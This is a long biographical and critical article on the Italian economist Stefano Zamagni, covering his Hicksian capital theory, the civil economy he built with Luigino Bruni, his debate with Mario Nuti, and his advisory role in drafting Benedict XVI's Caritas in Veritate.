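# Stefano Zamagni: career and works of a Bologna economist and Vatican adviser

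## Education, the Bologna chair and early economic theory, 1966 to the mid-1990s

Stefano Zamagni, born in Rimini in 1943, is an Italian economist who held a chair at the University of Bologna from 1979 to 2013. He is best known for civil economy, an approach that treats reciprocity (giving in hope of a response, without insisting on an equal return) as part of how markets work. He also advised the Holy See for decades and was president of its Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences from 2019 to 2023. Most of this work came in the second half of his career, after about twenty-five years in which he worked mainly on the theory of consumption, production and capital.

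### Milan, Oxford, Parma, Bologna

Zamagni graduated in economics from the Catholic University in Milan in March 1966, with a thesis on poverty and development in the third world. He told Luigino Bruni in the interview *Stefano Zamagni* (1996) that he was still grateful to his supervisor, Luigi Frey, for letting him approach the subject in his own way. He stayed on as a volunteer assistant until 1969. His first article, in 1967, dealt with how underdeveloped countries should choose their public investments.

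Zamagni then spent four years at Linacre College, Oxford, on a scholarship. John Hicks, who shared the 1972 Nobel prize in economics, supervised him, and James Mirrlees, a later laureate, tutored him in mathematics and economic analysis. Zamagni described these years to Bruni as preparation for a doctorate, though neither the English nor the Italian version of the University of Bologna's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an Oxford degree. Back in Italy, he lectured at Parma from 1973, won the national competition for a chair at thirty-three, and moved to Bologna in 1979.

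He also taught at the Bologna campus of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, now SAIS Europe. According to both CVs, he began teaching there in 1977 and became associate director in 1982. The Comune di Rimini's *Biografia di Stefano Zamagni* (1997) lists him as vice-director from 1977, while the Home Renaissance Foundation's profile *Stefano Zamagni* lists him as adjunct professor only from 1983. The CV dates are more likely to be correct. The Rimini biography seems to have merged the start of his teaching with his appointment as associate director.

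Zamagni chaired the university's Department of Economics between 1985 and 1993. His English CV lists one continuous term, while the Italian version lists two, with a gap from 1988 to 1991. He was then dean of the Faculty of Economics until 1996. During these years he also sat on the executive committee of the Italian Economic Association (1986 to 1989), was its vice-president (1989 to 1992), and joined the executive committee of the International Economic Association, serving until 1999.

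He retired from the chair in 2013 but still teaches at Bologna as an unpaid adjunct, mostly on ethics and markets. ProMarket's *Stefano Zamagni* still lists him as a professor of economics at Bologna, and the University of Bologna's page *Stefano Zamagni* gives "Adjunct professor" at the top but his old title in the text below. The European SPES Institute's *Stefano Zamagni* correctly describes him as a retired professor who still teaches.

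### Consumers, capital and the traverse

Standard theory assumes that consumers can rank any two baskets of goods and that their rankings are consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists call this consistency transitivity, and with some further assumptions they derive demand from it. Zamagni published a critical exposition of the theory in the 1970s, and in 1979 a book on the work of Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born American who had criticized it from within. Georgescu-Roegen doubted that people can trade every want against every other at some rate. A man dying of thirst will not accept any amount of bread instead of water. If wants are ordered by urgency in this way, no single number for "utility" can represent them. Zamagni told Bruni that the critique attracted him because it was constructive as well as penetrating. He returned to it in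 a dictionary entry on Georgescu-Roegen in 1987, an article in the *Economic Journal* with Andrea Maneschi in 1997, and an assessment of the consumer theory in 1999.

His other subject came from Hicks, whose *Capital and Time* (1973) asked what happens to an economy while it changes from one technique to another. Zamagni wrote an appendix for the Italian edition that same year. *The Hicksian Traverse* (Bidard, 2024) describes an economy moving along a regular path with one kind of machine when someone invents a cheaper method. Firms then build only the new machine but keep using the old ones until they wear out. Hicks called the path from the old regular state to the new one the traverse. He studied it under two alternative assumptions, one that everybody stays employed throughout and the other that the wage is fixed and the number of jobs adjusts.

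In the fixed-wage version employment follows a simple rule. Write *w* for the wage, *B* for the output of consumption goods and *Q* for what the owners of capital consume. The number of people at work, *A*, then satisfies

*wA* = *B* − *Q*.

If output drops and the owners consume as much as before, employment must fall. Output will drop if the new machine takes more labour to build than the old one, even if it takes much less to run.

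David Ricardo had noticed this in 1821, in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of his *Principles*. Amendola and Gaffard (2009), in *Revisiting the 'machinery effect'*, go through his figures. A capitalist has £7,000 in fixed capital and £13,000 for wages. His workers normally produce goods worth £15,000 a year, of which he consumes £2,000 as profit and keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half the men build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and necessaries. He is as rich as before, but after he takes his £2,000, only £5,500 is left for wages.

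In an invented example, a hundred workers make 120 units of wage goods (the things workers live on). Each worker earns 1 unit, and the owners consume the other 20. Twenty workers then move to building machines, and the remaining eighty make 96 units. Until the machines run, the owners can employ at most 96 people, and only if they consume nothing themselves. If they still consume 20 units, they can pay 76 people.

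The machines now start running and are assumed to need no upkeep. If they raise output per worker from 1.2 units to 1.6, the 76 workers make 121.6 units, which leaves enough to employ 101 after the owners take their 20, so employment recovers quickly. But if the machines raise output per worker only to 1.25 units, the 76 make 95, which leaves enough to employ 75 in the next round and fewer in each round after that. With all hundred workers employed, the same machines would have raised total output from 120 units to 125. The economy shrinks because too much of the wage fund went into building them.

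Zamagni worked on this kind of case in *Ricardo and Hayek effects in a fixwage model of traverse* (1984). The article appeared in a supplement to *Oxford Economic Papers*, which Clarendon Press also issued as a book for Hicks's eightieth birthday, *Economic Theory And Hicksian Themes* (1984). Amartya Sen was among the other contributors. In the article, "Hayek effect" means something close to the bad ending above, in which investment funds run short and firms have to start fewer new production processes.

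Zamagni (2018), in *Ricardo–Hayek Effect*, an entry he first wrote for the 1987 edition of the *New Palgrave* dictionary, tries to clarify inconsistent terminology by separating two questions: why firms adopt a new method, and how it affects employment once they have adopted it. Ricardo held that a rise in wages encourages capitalists to substitute machinery for labour. In 1939 Friedrich Hayek turned this into a claim about wages relative to the prices of final goods. When that ratio changes, he argued, so does the relative profitability of methods that use labour and capital in different proportions. Hayek called this the Ricardo effect, while Joseph Schumpeter, in the same year, called the influence of factor prices on new methods the Hayek effect. Zamagni proposed "Ricardo–Hayek effect" for the cause of adoption, leaving "machinery effect" for the effect on employment.

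In Hayek's version, a fall in wages relative to prices favours quick, labour-heavy methods, and a rise favours machinery. Suppose product prices rise by 2 per cent while wages stay the same. A firm that turns its capital over four times a year gains the extra margin four times, roughly 8 per cent a year, while a firm whose capital is tied up in machinery for two years gains about 1 per cent a year. Hayek (1942) admitted in *The Ricardo Effect* that he had borrowed Ricardo's name hoping to make an old argument of his own easier to accept, and that critics had convinced him it did not help.

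Economists also dispute whether the machinery effect is real. In 1994 Paul Samuelson called Ricardo's conclusion a fallacy. He argued that wages are only one of the outlays employers advance, and that the total paid in wages results from how the economy settles, so it cannot determine the level of wages. Amendola and Gaffard reply that Samuelson had the wrong fund in mind, because the classical economists meant all the capital that is free at the start of production, before anyone has invested it in machines or materials. Samuelson's objection is a good one against comparisons of two settled economies, but it has less force for the years in between, which Hicks and Zamagni modelled, when machines are half built and wage goods are short.

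Bidard is pessimistic about the full-employment version. A traverse that keeps everyone at work from any starting point exists only if the new method never needs more labour late in its life than early, a condition he finds hard to justify. He also thinks nobody has taken the analysis much further than Hicks did in 1973. This is harsh on Zamagni, whom he does not cite, but it suggests how few people have worked on the problem.

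Zamagni was also one of Hicks's main interpreters. He co-chaired the International Economic Association's 1988 conference in Bologna on Hicks's 1939 book, *Value and Capital*, and edited the proceedings with Lionel McKenzie. The chapters include *Hicksian Themes on Stability* (Hahn, 1991). He wrote introductions to two Italian editions of Hicks, and in 2008 edited another volume with Roberto Scazzieri and Sen. When Bruni asked which school he belonged to, Zamagni named Hicks's, but explained why it was hardly a school. Some people had classed Hicks as neoclassical and others as a Keynesian before Keynes. Zamagni admired his openness to rival lines of thought.

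### Textbooks and the history of economics

Italian students of those years were more likely to know Zamagni through his textbooks. The 660-page *Economia Politica*, on prices, markets and distribution, appeared in 1984 and had reached nine editions, according to the Italian CV. Blackwell published his *Microeconomic Theory* in 1987. He then published a general text with Terenzio Cozzi in 1989 and a microeconomics text with Flavio Delbono in 1997. Bruni noted that the microeconomics manual opened with a long part on the history of economic thought, which hardly any modern text did.

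He then wrote a book on that history with Ernesto Screpanti, *Profilo di storia del pensiero economico*, published in 1989. Oxford University Press published an English edition in 1993, and Spanish and Greek translations followed. The book's success surprised him. He cared about the subject for methodological reasons. He told Bruni that economics is not a "Darwinian" science, in which fitter theories eliminate their predecessors. Economic theories depend on historical conditions, so a theory that fails in one period may still hold in another. People who know the history are less likely to treat the current theory as final.

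One objection to this view is that it makes progress in economics hard to recognise, since any discarded theory might later prove useful. But an example from his own field gives the view some support. Many had regarded Ricardo's chapter on machinery as a mistake, yet 150 years later Hicks found in it a problem that growth theory had no tools to analyse.

In the 1990s Zamagni edited books on organised crime and altruism, two subjects that standard textbooks leave out. *Mercati illegali e mafie* (1993) covered the economics of organised crime, which was also the theme of an international conference in Bologna that June. In 1999 he and Gianluca Fiorentini edited a three-volume English collection on the same subject. *The Economics of Altruism* appeared in 1995. Both subjects fit poorly with a theory of self-interested people trading under the law, because mafias do business where no court will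 enforce a contract and donors give away things they could have sold.

### Sen, Rawls and the morality of markets

Zamagni was writing about justice by the early 1980s, although he has a reputation as a latecomer to ethics. In 1982 he wrote on John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, for the research institute of the Johns Hopkins centre in Bologna, and in 1983 on efficiency, justice and morality in a market economy. A 1986 paper examined welfarism, the view that only people's welfare counts in judging a state of affairs, and consequentialism, the view that only outcomes count in judging an act. That year he also introduced an Italian collection of Sen's essays, and in 1987 he published notes on Sen's account of hunger. By 1994 he had published a book on the subject, *Economia ed etica*, and a paper on the limits of what he called the implicit morality of the market.

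When Bruni asked about the "delay", Zamagni denied there had been one and pointed to his thesis on poverty. He said Hicks had taught him that an economist must master the theory before bringing ethics into it, or the ethics will only be a preface or closing paragraph added to technical work. For the same reason, he kept Catholic vocabulary out of his scientific papers and told his students to do the same, since it alienates readers who do not share the faith. He acknowledged that requests from the Church had drawn him deeper into ethical questions in recent years; he had been a Vatican consultor since 1991.

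Zamagni started from the idea of rationality, which he thought economists used in two senses and regularly confused. In the formal sense, a person is rational if his choices are consistent, whatever he is after. But then nothing counts as irrational, so an economist who sees a man drinking petrol must conclude that he prefers petrol to other drinks. In the substantive sense, a rational person maximises his own interest, but people often do not do this. Zamagni concluded that any usable theory of rationality has ethical content, and that economics therefore cannot be free of value judgements. He rejected the separation of economics from ethics but thought economics could keep its autonomy, meaning its own methods and capacity to produce knowledge.

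Bruni put to Zamagni the classic reply of Vilfredo Pareto, that blaming economics for ignoring morals was like blaming a theory of chess for ignoring cookery. Zamagni answered that Pareto ended up endorsing a double morality, one for the economist at work and another for the same person as a citizen. This does not quite answer Pareto, who was defending abstraction, which every science uses. Zamagni had a better argument in what he called the double hermeneutic. A wrong weather forecast does not change the weather, but a wrong forecast of the exchange rate between the lira and the mark tends to bring about the rate it predicted if enough traders believe it. Economists therefore bear a responsibility for the use of their models that astronomers do not. This is persuasive about responsibility, but Zamagni still needs the argument about rationality to show that the models themselves contain value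 judgements.

Zamagni admired Rawls but thought he was wrong to try to define justice without first settling what is good. For Zamagni, this reduces justice to fair procedure, since people cannot call a society just until they agree on what it should pursue. The charge is a little too strong, because Rawls did rely on what he called a thin theory of the good, a list of things that anyone would want whatever their aims. Zamagni's real quarrel must be with how thin that theory is. He preferred Sen's approach. On his reading, free-market liberals want the state to equalise starting points and socialists want it to equalise results, but both are thinking about resources. Sen would have the state equalise "capabilities", meaning what each person is actually able to do and be.

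Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, was at its height when Bruni and Zamagni spoke. Bruni wondered whether it might be the new synthesis economists were looking for, but Zamagni thought it was not. He saw great merit in how economists had learned from it to think about relations between people. But its models assume players who already want to play, he said, and researchers newly studying why they do were having to borrow from sociology, politics and ethics. He added that gifts and reciprocity are hard to express in its terms, and he went on to build civil economy around them.

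## Civil economy and the work with Luigino Bruni, from the 1990s

Luigino Bruni interviewed Zamagni in 1996 and later became his co-author. Together they developed civil economy and traced its history to eighteenth-century Naples and Milan. They argued that economists there had treated reciprocity as part of the market, and that the profession later forgot this idea.

### The books

Zamagni was using the term "civil economy" before his first book with Bruni. He wrote a chapter on civil economy in Italian society in 1997 and edited a volume in 1998 whose title means "non-profit as civil economy". He also taught the practical side. According to his English CV from the University of Bologna, he directed a master's programme on cooperative firms from 1996 and headed a diploma course on cooperatives and non-profits at Forlì from 1997 to 2000.

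Bruni is an economist and historian of economic thought at LUMSA University in Rome. He and Zamagni published *Economia civile* in 2004, and it was later translated into six languages. The English edition, *Civil Economy* (Bruni and Zamagni, 2007), traces an Italian tradition from the fifteenth-century civic humanists to the Enlightenment and explains why it dropped out of debate. Zamagni's own *L'economia del bene comune* ("The economy of the common good") came out the same year.

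Bruni and Zamagni then edited a dictionary of civil economy (2009) and wrote a microeconomics textbook with Leonardo Becchetti (2010). Their *Handbook on the Economics of Reciprocity and Social Enterprise* followed in 2013, with at least 37 chapters by many contributors, including *The common good* by Argandoña (2013). *L'economia civile* appeared in 2015 and in English a year later as *Civil economy*. In it, they blame global financial capitalism for eroding the morality on which trade depends. They published a Spanish manual with Becchetti and a fourth author in 2020.

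Judging by their separate publications, the historical half of the argument probably owes more to Bruni and the institutional half more to Zamagni. In 2000 Bruni wrote about trust in Hume, Smith and Genovesi with the British economist Robert Sugden, and he later wrote a history of happiness in economics. Zamagni's papers deal more with welfare policy, cooperatives and the theory of choice.

### Three principles

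Zamagni distinguishes three ways things pass from one person to another. In an exchange of equivalents, I give you something on condition that you give me something of equal value. In redistribution, the state takes from some people and gives to others. In reciprocity, as Zamagni describes it in *The Common Good as Principle for Business*, I give freely so that you can give in turn, to me or to somebody else, according to your means.

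Zamagni, following Aristotle, says that exchange requires an equivalent return, while reciprocity requires a proportional one. Suppose a neighbour looks after your child for an afternoon. If she charges €40, you have a contract, and a court could make you pay. If she never wants anything back, her help is a pure gift. Under reciprocity, she hopes you will help when you can, but you may do less than she did, do it a year later, or help a third family instead.

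Zamagni thinks no society can live on contracts alone or gifts alone. He lists pure altruists with free riders as enemies of the common good, because pure altruists give up their own interests entirely.

In *Reciprocity, Civil Economy, Common Good*, Zamagni argues that economists leave out "relational goods" such as friendship and trust, where the relationship itself is the good. They usually treat reciprocity as a slow kind of exchange, in which I help you now because I expect you to repay me. I can buy meat from a stranger and go to another butcher if he disappoints me, but I cannot replace a friend in the same way, because a relational good exists only between people who know who the other is.

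Zamagni cites the sociologist Richard Titmuss, who reported in 1970 that paying people for their blood led to fewer donations and worse blood. If payment only added to people's existing motives, donations should have risen, so Zamagni infers that money can drive out the wish to help. He also argues that firms give to charity because their customers like it, and that these customers must care about other people, since they don't benefit themselves. This shows that many customers are not purely selfish, but they could just as well be altruists, and Zamagni does not think altruism can hold a society together. Neither example shows that reciprocity could be the basis for much of ordinary trade.

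Zamagni thinks a civil market has room for all three principles. In *Civil Economy*, Zamagni (2018) dates this kind of market to the fifteenth century and says that capitalism began to displace it in the late sixteenth, but fully replaced it only with the industrial revolution. He objects to the modern arrangement in which markets produce wealth and the state then redistributes it, which he compares to carrying water in a bucket full of holes.

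In Zamagni's account, civil and capitalist markets share the division of labour, growth and free enterprise, but people use them for different purposes. In a civil market they divide labour so that less skilled people can find work, and in a capitalist one they do so to raise output. Zamagni cites the English mathematician Charles Babbage for the capitalist version. But by Zamagni's own summary, Babbage praised the division of labour because it let illiterate workers into production without costly training, which also gives unskilled people work. If the mechanisms are the same and only the intentions differ, an outsider would find it hard to tell the two kinds of market apart.

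Zamagni's 2009 account of the civil market also raises a logical difficulty. He wrote that the capitalist market is one species of civil market, but then we already live in a civil market and have nothing to go back to. The 2018 article instead treats the civil and capitalist markets as two models of the market economy. This is more coherent, but it means the civil market needs features of its own. The obvious candidate is room for reciprocity, which Zamagni sees in continental Europe's cooperatives, mutual-aid companies and industrial districts.

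### The common good as a product

Zamagni contrasts the common good with the total good. He compares the total good to a sum, in which one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and the common good to a product, in which a single zero makes the result zero. The table applies both calculations to invented welfare figures for three people.

| Welfare | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 64 |
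| 0, 7, 7 | 14 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 5 | 13 | 75 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 12 | 54 |

Someone who maximises the sum will prefer 0, 7, 7 to 4, 4, 4, even though it leaves one of the three people with nothing. Because the product of 0, 7, 7 is zero, someone who maximises the product will choose 4, 4, 4. Zamagni concludes that the logic of the common good allows no trade-offs between people.

The arithmetic does not support so strong a conclusion. The product for 3, 5, 5 is higher than for 4, 4, 4, although one person has less. Multiplication rules out reducing anybody to zero and counts a loss more heavily the less the loser has, but it allows other trade-offs. A strict ban on trade-offs would also rule out redistribution, one of Zamagni's own three principles. Moving from 10, 1, 1 to 6, 3, 3, for example, takes four units from the richest person but raises the product from 10 to 54.

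A product also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every figure turns 4, 4, 4 into 14, 14, 14, with a product of 2,744, and 0, 7, 7 into 10, 17, 17, with a product of 2,890. The ranking reverses, though nobody's life has changed. Anyone who wanted to judge policies this way would first have to decide whether zero means death, destitution, or perhaps exclusion from the community.

The image also fits poorly with Zamagni's own definition of the common good, which is that people can enjoy their share of it only if everyone else enjoys theirs. *Bodies politic* (Pabst, 2026), a sympathetic account of the tradition, similarly identifies the common good with goods that people share, such as work, family, health and education. A product instead combines separate amounts of private welfare into one number. The image works best as an illustration of a moral rule that society may not abandon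 anyone. Zamagni's reason for the rule is that each person is a human being. Many readers will accept that reason, but the multiplication offers no further argument to a utilitarian who rejects it.

Zamagni thinks utilitarian thinking is so ingrained that even the Church has confused the two ideas. He criticises the Second Vatican Council for defining the common good as the sum of the social conditions that help people and groups fulfil themselves, which makes it a means to private ends. He prefers the Church's 2004 compendium of social doctrine, which describes the common good as indivisible.

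### Naples, Halle and Adam Smith

In a June 2026 interview for Corriere del Ticino's *L'economia di Francesco, ricerca del bene comune*, Zamagni said that civil economy was born in Naples in 1753, when the philosopher and abbot Antonio Genovesi received the world's first chair of economics. He had also given the 1753 date in 2018.

Genovesi's chair was almost certainly founded in 1754. *The cornerstones* (2016), a chapter of Zamagni's book with Bruni, gives this later date, as does Audegean's *Genovesi, Antonio*. The chair was officially in commerce and mechanics, but Genovesi called what he taught *economia civile*, according to *Economic essays*, a volume in honour of the economist John Bates Clark. Bartolomeo Intieri, a Tuscan entrepreneur, paid for the chair on condition that Genovesi hold it and lecture in Italian. Modena founded a chair with "civil economy" in its title in 1772.

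It is also unclear whether the Naples chair in economics was the first. In 1727 King Frederick William of Prussia gave a man named Gasser a chair at Halle in "Oeconomie, Policey und Cammersachen", roughly economics, public administration and state finance. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, Frankfurt an der Oder got a similar chair the same year. These professors taught cameral science, which prepared officials to manage a ruler's lands and revenues.

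Whether that counts as economics depends partly on the definition. Audegean still calls Genovesi the world's first professor of economics. But Rössner (2021), in *The Political Economies of Happiness*, treats cameralism as the main continental tradition of thinking about commercial society. *The cornerstones* words the claim more carefully than Zamagni did in his interview, calling the Naples chair the first in Europe "for which we have any trace". Even this is doubtful, since Gasser published his economics lectures in 1729. The Natural Law Database safely limits the claim to Italy.

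In *On the Concept of ‘Felicitas Publica’ in Eighteenth-Century Political Economy*, D'Onofrio (2015) denies that Genovesi taught something different in kind from the Germans, an argument Zamagni could still use to defend his claim. Bruni had presented Genovesi's "public happiness" as a continuation of Aristotle's idea that people flourish together. D'Onofrio argues that it came from German natural law and meant the aim of a good absolute monarch. He considers "civil" and "political" economy different only in name, because "civil" comes from the Latin word for city and "political" from the Greek.

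Bruni (2017), in *On the Concept of Economia Civile and “Felicitas Publica”*, replied partly by counting references. In his economics lectures, Genovesi mentions Plato forty times and Aristotle fifty, but never quotes Christian Wolff, the German philosopher whose influence D'Onofrio had stressed. This is weak evidence, as Bruni half admits, because writers absorb ideas without citing them, and Genovesi did quote Wolff in a Latin work of 1745. Bruni's argument about trust is better. Genovesi distinguished trust in other people's honesty, trust in the funds behind a debt, and trust in promises that the state enforces, and he thought the other two rested on honesty. If so, a king cannot create commerce by decree among people who distrust each other. D'Onofrio is probably right that Genovesi wrote for a reforming monarch, but this part of Genovesi's theory does not start from the monarch's power.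 Sabetti (2012), in *Public Happiness as the Wealth of Nations*, also presents Naples as a producer of economic ideas that complemented those from elsewhere.

The contrast with Adam Smith is less sharp than Zamagni now makes it. In *Fraternity*, Bruni and Sugden (2008) read Smith as saying that each party to a trade pursues his own interest within the law of contract. They find in Genovesi the idea that both parties also intend to help each other. On this view, a baker and a customer who agree on a price that suits them both are also acting together, and each means the other to gain. Bruni and Sugden call the differences "subtle but significant" and also see many similarities.

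Zamagni has read Smith in two ways. In *Reciprocity, Civil Economy, Common Good*, which cites nothing later than 2007, he called Smith a civil economist. Smith wrote that only a beggar chooses to depend "chiefly" on the benevolence of others, and Zamagni took that word to mean that benevolence has some role in economic life. He also noted that Smith thought commerce made people honest, while Genovesi stressed that people had to trust each other before commerce could grow. By 2018 he had placed Smith in a line of thinkers, from Hobbes and Mandeville to Bentham, who held that people are too selfish for virtue. In 2026 he said that Smith's political economy had replaced civil economy. The earlier reading is better because it takes account of Smith's moral philosophy, which begins from people's natural interest in the fortunes of others.

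### The exchange with Mario Nuti

In July 2009 D. Mario Nuti, an Italian specialist in comparative economic systems, wrote a scathing blog post about Benedict XVI's new encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*. He thought one of its few novelties was its reliance on non-profit organisations, which he described as a pet concern of Zamagni's, and he doubted that they could cope with a deep crisis. Zamagni protested in a friendly e-mail, and Nuti replied to it point by point in *On Charity and Truth* (2009).

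Zamagni wrote that he had been fighting the non-profit approach for years. He said its supporters take capitalism as given, accept that both markets and states fail, and use non-profits to fill the gaps and prevent unrest. Civil economy would instead change the logic of the capitalist market from inside in order to go beyond it, which he thought was also what the young Marx had intended. He called this the true "revolutionary" road. In his view, left-wing politicians invoked a revolution they knew would never come, while right-wing politicians backed corporate philanthropy as a cosmetic measure. He argued that parts of civil society were meanwhile changing the market themselves, and that politics needed only to speed up a transition that was already possible.

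Nuti accepted the correction, but said he was surely not alone in linking Zamagni with non-profits. The title of the 1998 volume supports his point. Zamagni's position was probably still consistent, because he objected to the subordinate role of these organisations. *Reciprocity, Civil Economy, Common Good* rejects two models of welfare, one in which charities carry out the state's decisions and one in which they look after people the market has left behind. Zamagni wanted such organisations to share in the decisions and to have their own income.

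Nuti was less receptive to the idea of a civil market. He had never heard the term, and an internet search turned up little except Zamagni's writings and the distinction between civilian and military. He looked for specifics in a September 2008 lecture by Zamagni and found three: more ethical finance, microcredit and fair trade. Zamagni had said that ethical finance already controlled 20 per cent of global transactions, but he had not defined ethical finance or given a source for the figure. He had also conceded that fair trade was stagnant.

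Nuti then asked how the system would work. Would anyone control prices, and would markets clear, meaning that supply would match demand? Zamagni had said that a civil market would not be "Darwinian", so who would pick the winners? Would the state or collectives own firms? Who would redistribute what to whom, and how would an economy make the transition? He also questioned the idea of equivalent value, asking which oil price had been the equivalent one when a barrel had cost anything between $9 and $148 over the previous twenty years. If it is always the market price, "exchange of equivalents" means no more than trade at the going price. Nuti concluded that the little Zamagni had told him about the system he wanted amounted to "only a marginal reform of the capitalist system".

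Zamagni's writings partly answer Nuti, though he did not frame them as a reply. The 2018 article implies that prices would work much as they do now, since civil and capitalist markets share the same mechanisms. On ownership, Zamagni recommends in *Common Goods and the Civil Economy* that communities manage common resources themselves.

The fullest design, in *Reciprocity, Civil Economy, Common Good*, is for welfare services such as health care and child care. Zamagni calls it a "social-quality market". The state gives tax money to the people who need a service, for instance as vouchers. It also certifies the providers and ensures there are several. Users choose among them and help shape the service, while providers compete on quality at equal cost. The state may provide a service itself only if it can show that the benefits outweigh the costs. If a cooperative and a company would run a nursery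 equally well, Zamagni would favour the cooperative because its members have closer relations with each other.

He also proposes a scheme to finance charities. A shopper who spends €50 might receive a coupon worth 2 per cent of the bill, or €1, and give it to a charity of her choice. The shop would then pay the charity that amount. Charities would have to explain themselves to the public to win coupons, and shoppers loyal to a charity would press firms to raise the percentage. Zamagni does not address the obvious drawback that people who spend more would have more say and unpopular causes could lose out.

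This partly answers Nuti's question of who would redistribute what to whom, at least in welfare services. It does not cover oil, steel or banking, and Zamagni acknowledged that social-quality markets did not yet exist. Pabst cites individual firms as working examples. Mondragón, a worker-owned Basque cooperative, employed over 70,000 people and took in more than €11 billion in 2024. More than 700 businesses have joined the Economy of Communion, a network whose members divide their profits between helping people in need, promoting a "culture of giving" and expanding the business. Such firms show that companies with aims other than profit can survive in a capitalist market, as Zamagni's idea of change from within requires. But Mondragón has operated since the 1950s, and the economy around it is still capitalist. Nuti's question about the transition remains the hardest for civil economy to answer.

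## Adviser to the Vatican and head of Italy's charity agency, 1991 to 2018

Zamagni advised the Vatican while he was developing civil economy, a term that eventually appeared in a papal encyclical. Popes usually have help writing the encyclicals they sign. The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace usually provided the first material for those on social questions. This Vatican office studied and spread Catholic social teaching until a larger department took over its work in 2017. It relied partly on consultors, outside experts who prepare papers and comment on drafts but have no say over the final text.

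Zamagni became a consultor to the Council in 1991. His English CV from the University of Bologna lists him as a "member", but his Italian CV and the Holy See both use "consultor". He was also advising the Italian bishops' conference on its economic and social documents by the time of Bruni's 1996 interview, *Stefano Zamagni*.

### The economists' seminar of 1990

His first job for the Council came before the appointment. John Paul II was planning *Centesimus Annus*, an encyclical for the centenary of Leo XIII's 1891 letter on labour, and wanted economists' views. In an interview with the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2011), a research institute in Brazil, Zamagni said that the pope had asked him, through the Council, to organise a seminar with the world's best economists. Cardinal Jorge Mejía, then the Council's vice-president, gives a slightly different account in Oikonomia's *Development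 of the Social Teaching of John Paul II*, recalling that the pope asked him and the Council's president to gather the economists and that the Council's lay scholars helped them do so. Probably the churchmen received the commission and Zamagni did much of the inviting. He had known Sen since Oxford and sat on the executive committee of the International Economic Association.

The economists met on 5 November 1990 and had lunch with the pope, who told them that bishops came to his table more often and mostly complained about economists. The Argentine economist Juan Carlos de Pablo names twelve participants, including Sen, Kenneth Arrow, Robert Lucas and Partha Dasgupta. His *A la espera de la primera encíclica social del Papa Francisco* (2013) summarises what they wrote afterwards.

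A year after the Berlin Wall fell, the economists said little in favor of communism. Hendrik Houthakker argued that Marx's division of society into workers and owners no longer made sense, because much of a modern economy's capital is the workers' own skill. He saw no "third way" between communism and capitalism. Edmond Malinvaud wondered whether the Church should keep some distance from debates about economic systems, so that its message could apply to more than one. This advice is hard to reconcile with Zamagni's later hope that the Church would back a different kind of market.

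They disagreed more about redistribution. Ignazio Musu, who edited the proceedings with Zamagni, repeated Arthur Okun's image of carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. If the state takes €100 from a rich household, only €80 might reach a poor one, because taxes and benefits change how much people work. Zamagni later used a similar image to argue against leaving redistribution to the state. But Horst Siebert pointed out that an economy wastes talent when poor children cannot get an education, so some redistribution makes it more efficient. Arrow added that tax cuts for the rich in the 1980s had brought no evident gain in efficiency, while poverty had increased.

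Dasgupta attacked the idea that people without property can always sell their labour. He said that in a poor economy markets may leave many of them with no work, and that without redistribution they become destitute.

Reciprocity hardly comes up in de Pablo's summary. Dasgupta observed that an honest society spends less on monitoring and enforcement. Sen said that theory did not explain loyalty to firms or a sense of responsibility towards workers, though capitalism might depend on both. Musu asked whether theories of human behaviour change the behaviour itself. Nobody answered him, but Zamagni's "double hermeneutic" implies that they do.

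De Pablo attributes several remarks to Musu and none to Zamagni, who seems mainly to have organised the seminar and helped write the synthesis. Zamagni's CV dates the volume, *Social and Ethical Aspects of Economics*, to 1992, but the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Council's successor, gives 1991. A second seminar, with other economists, followed in early 1993. De Pablo, writing in 1994, knew of no book from it, but that year the Council published Musu and Zamagni's *World Development and Economic Institutions*, which is probably the record of that seminar.

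From 1999 to 2007 Zamagni was also president of the International Catholic Migration Commission in Geneva, which works with refugees and migrants. His CV lists no book on migration, though he co-edited a volume on multiculturalism in 2002 and joined the board of a migration journal.

### Who wrote *Caritas in Veritate*

Zamagni's best-known work for the Vatican was on Benedict XVI's *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), "Charity in Truth", an encyclical on development. Benedict had wanted it for 2007, the fortieth anniversary of Paul VI's encyclical on the same subject. Zamagni told the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos that the Council received the task at the end of 2005 and that he worked on the first draft. Bishops' conferences around the world and a selected group of readers then made conflicting comments, he said, which a smaller group under Cardinal William Levada, head of the Vatican's doctrinal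 office, had to reconcile. That group had eleven members: three cardinals, four bishops, three professors of theology and Zamagni, the only layman.

They even argued about the title. Some wanted *Veritas in Caritate*, a phrase from St Paul that Thomas Aquinas had adopted. Zamagni objected that the Church had other schools of theology besides Aquinas's, as Benedict himself had written. Benedict chose the title Zamagni preferred but, as Nuti pointed out, called the two phrases complementary in the text.

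At the presentation, Cardinal Renato Martino, the Council's president, said only that the drafting had taken longer than planned. The Catholic magazine Città Nuova (2009) reported that the financial crisis had forced a rewrite. Both explanations are compatible with Zamagni's, because the disagreements he described had surfaced by 2007, before the worst of the crisis.

Zamagni's work as a consultor and his part in presenting the encyclical are well documented. In a notice of 9 November 2013, published in Portuguese by the Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2013), the Holy See also confirmed that he "collaborated" in writing the text. Magister (2013), a journalist who covers the Vatican, could recall no comparable breach of the secrecy around an encyclical. The stronger claim, that he was one of Benedict's main collaborators, comes from biographical notes such as *Prof. Stefano Zamagni*, and the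 details about Levada's group come from Zamagni himself. None of these sources attributes a particular paragraph to him, so any closer estimate of his influence requires comparing the encyclical with his earlier work.

### Reciprocity and paragraph 46

Benedict XVI argues in paragraph 35 that a market governed only by the exchange of goods of equal value cannot produce the social cohesion it needs to work well. In the next paragraph he writes that friendship, solidarity and reciprocity belong within economic activity, not only outside it or "after" it. He also gives a practical reason. Perhaps the economy could once create wealth and leave politics to distribute it, but business now crosses borders while governments' authority remains mainly local. If governments can no longer reliably correct the results afterwards, people must apply justice while they produce and trade.

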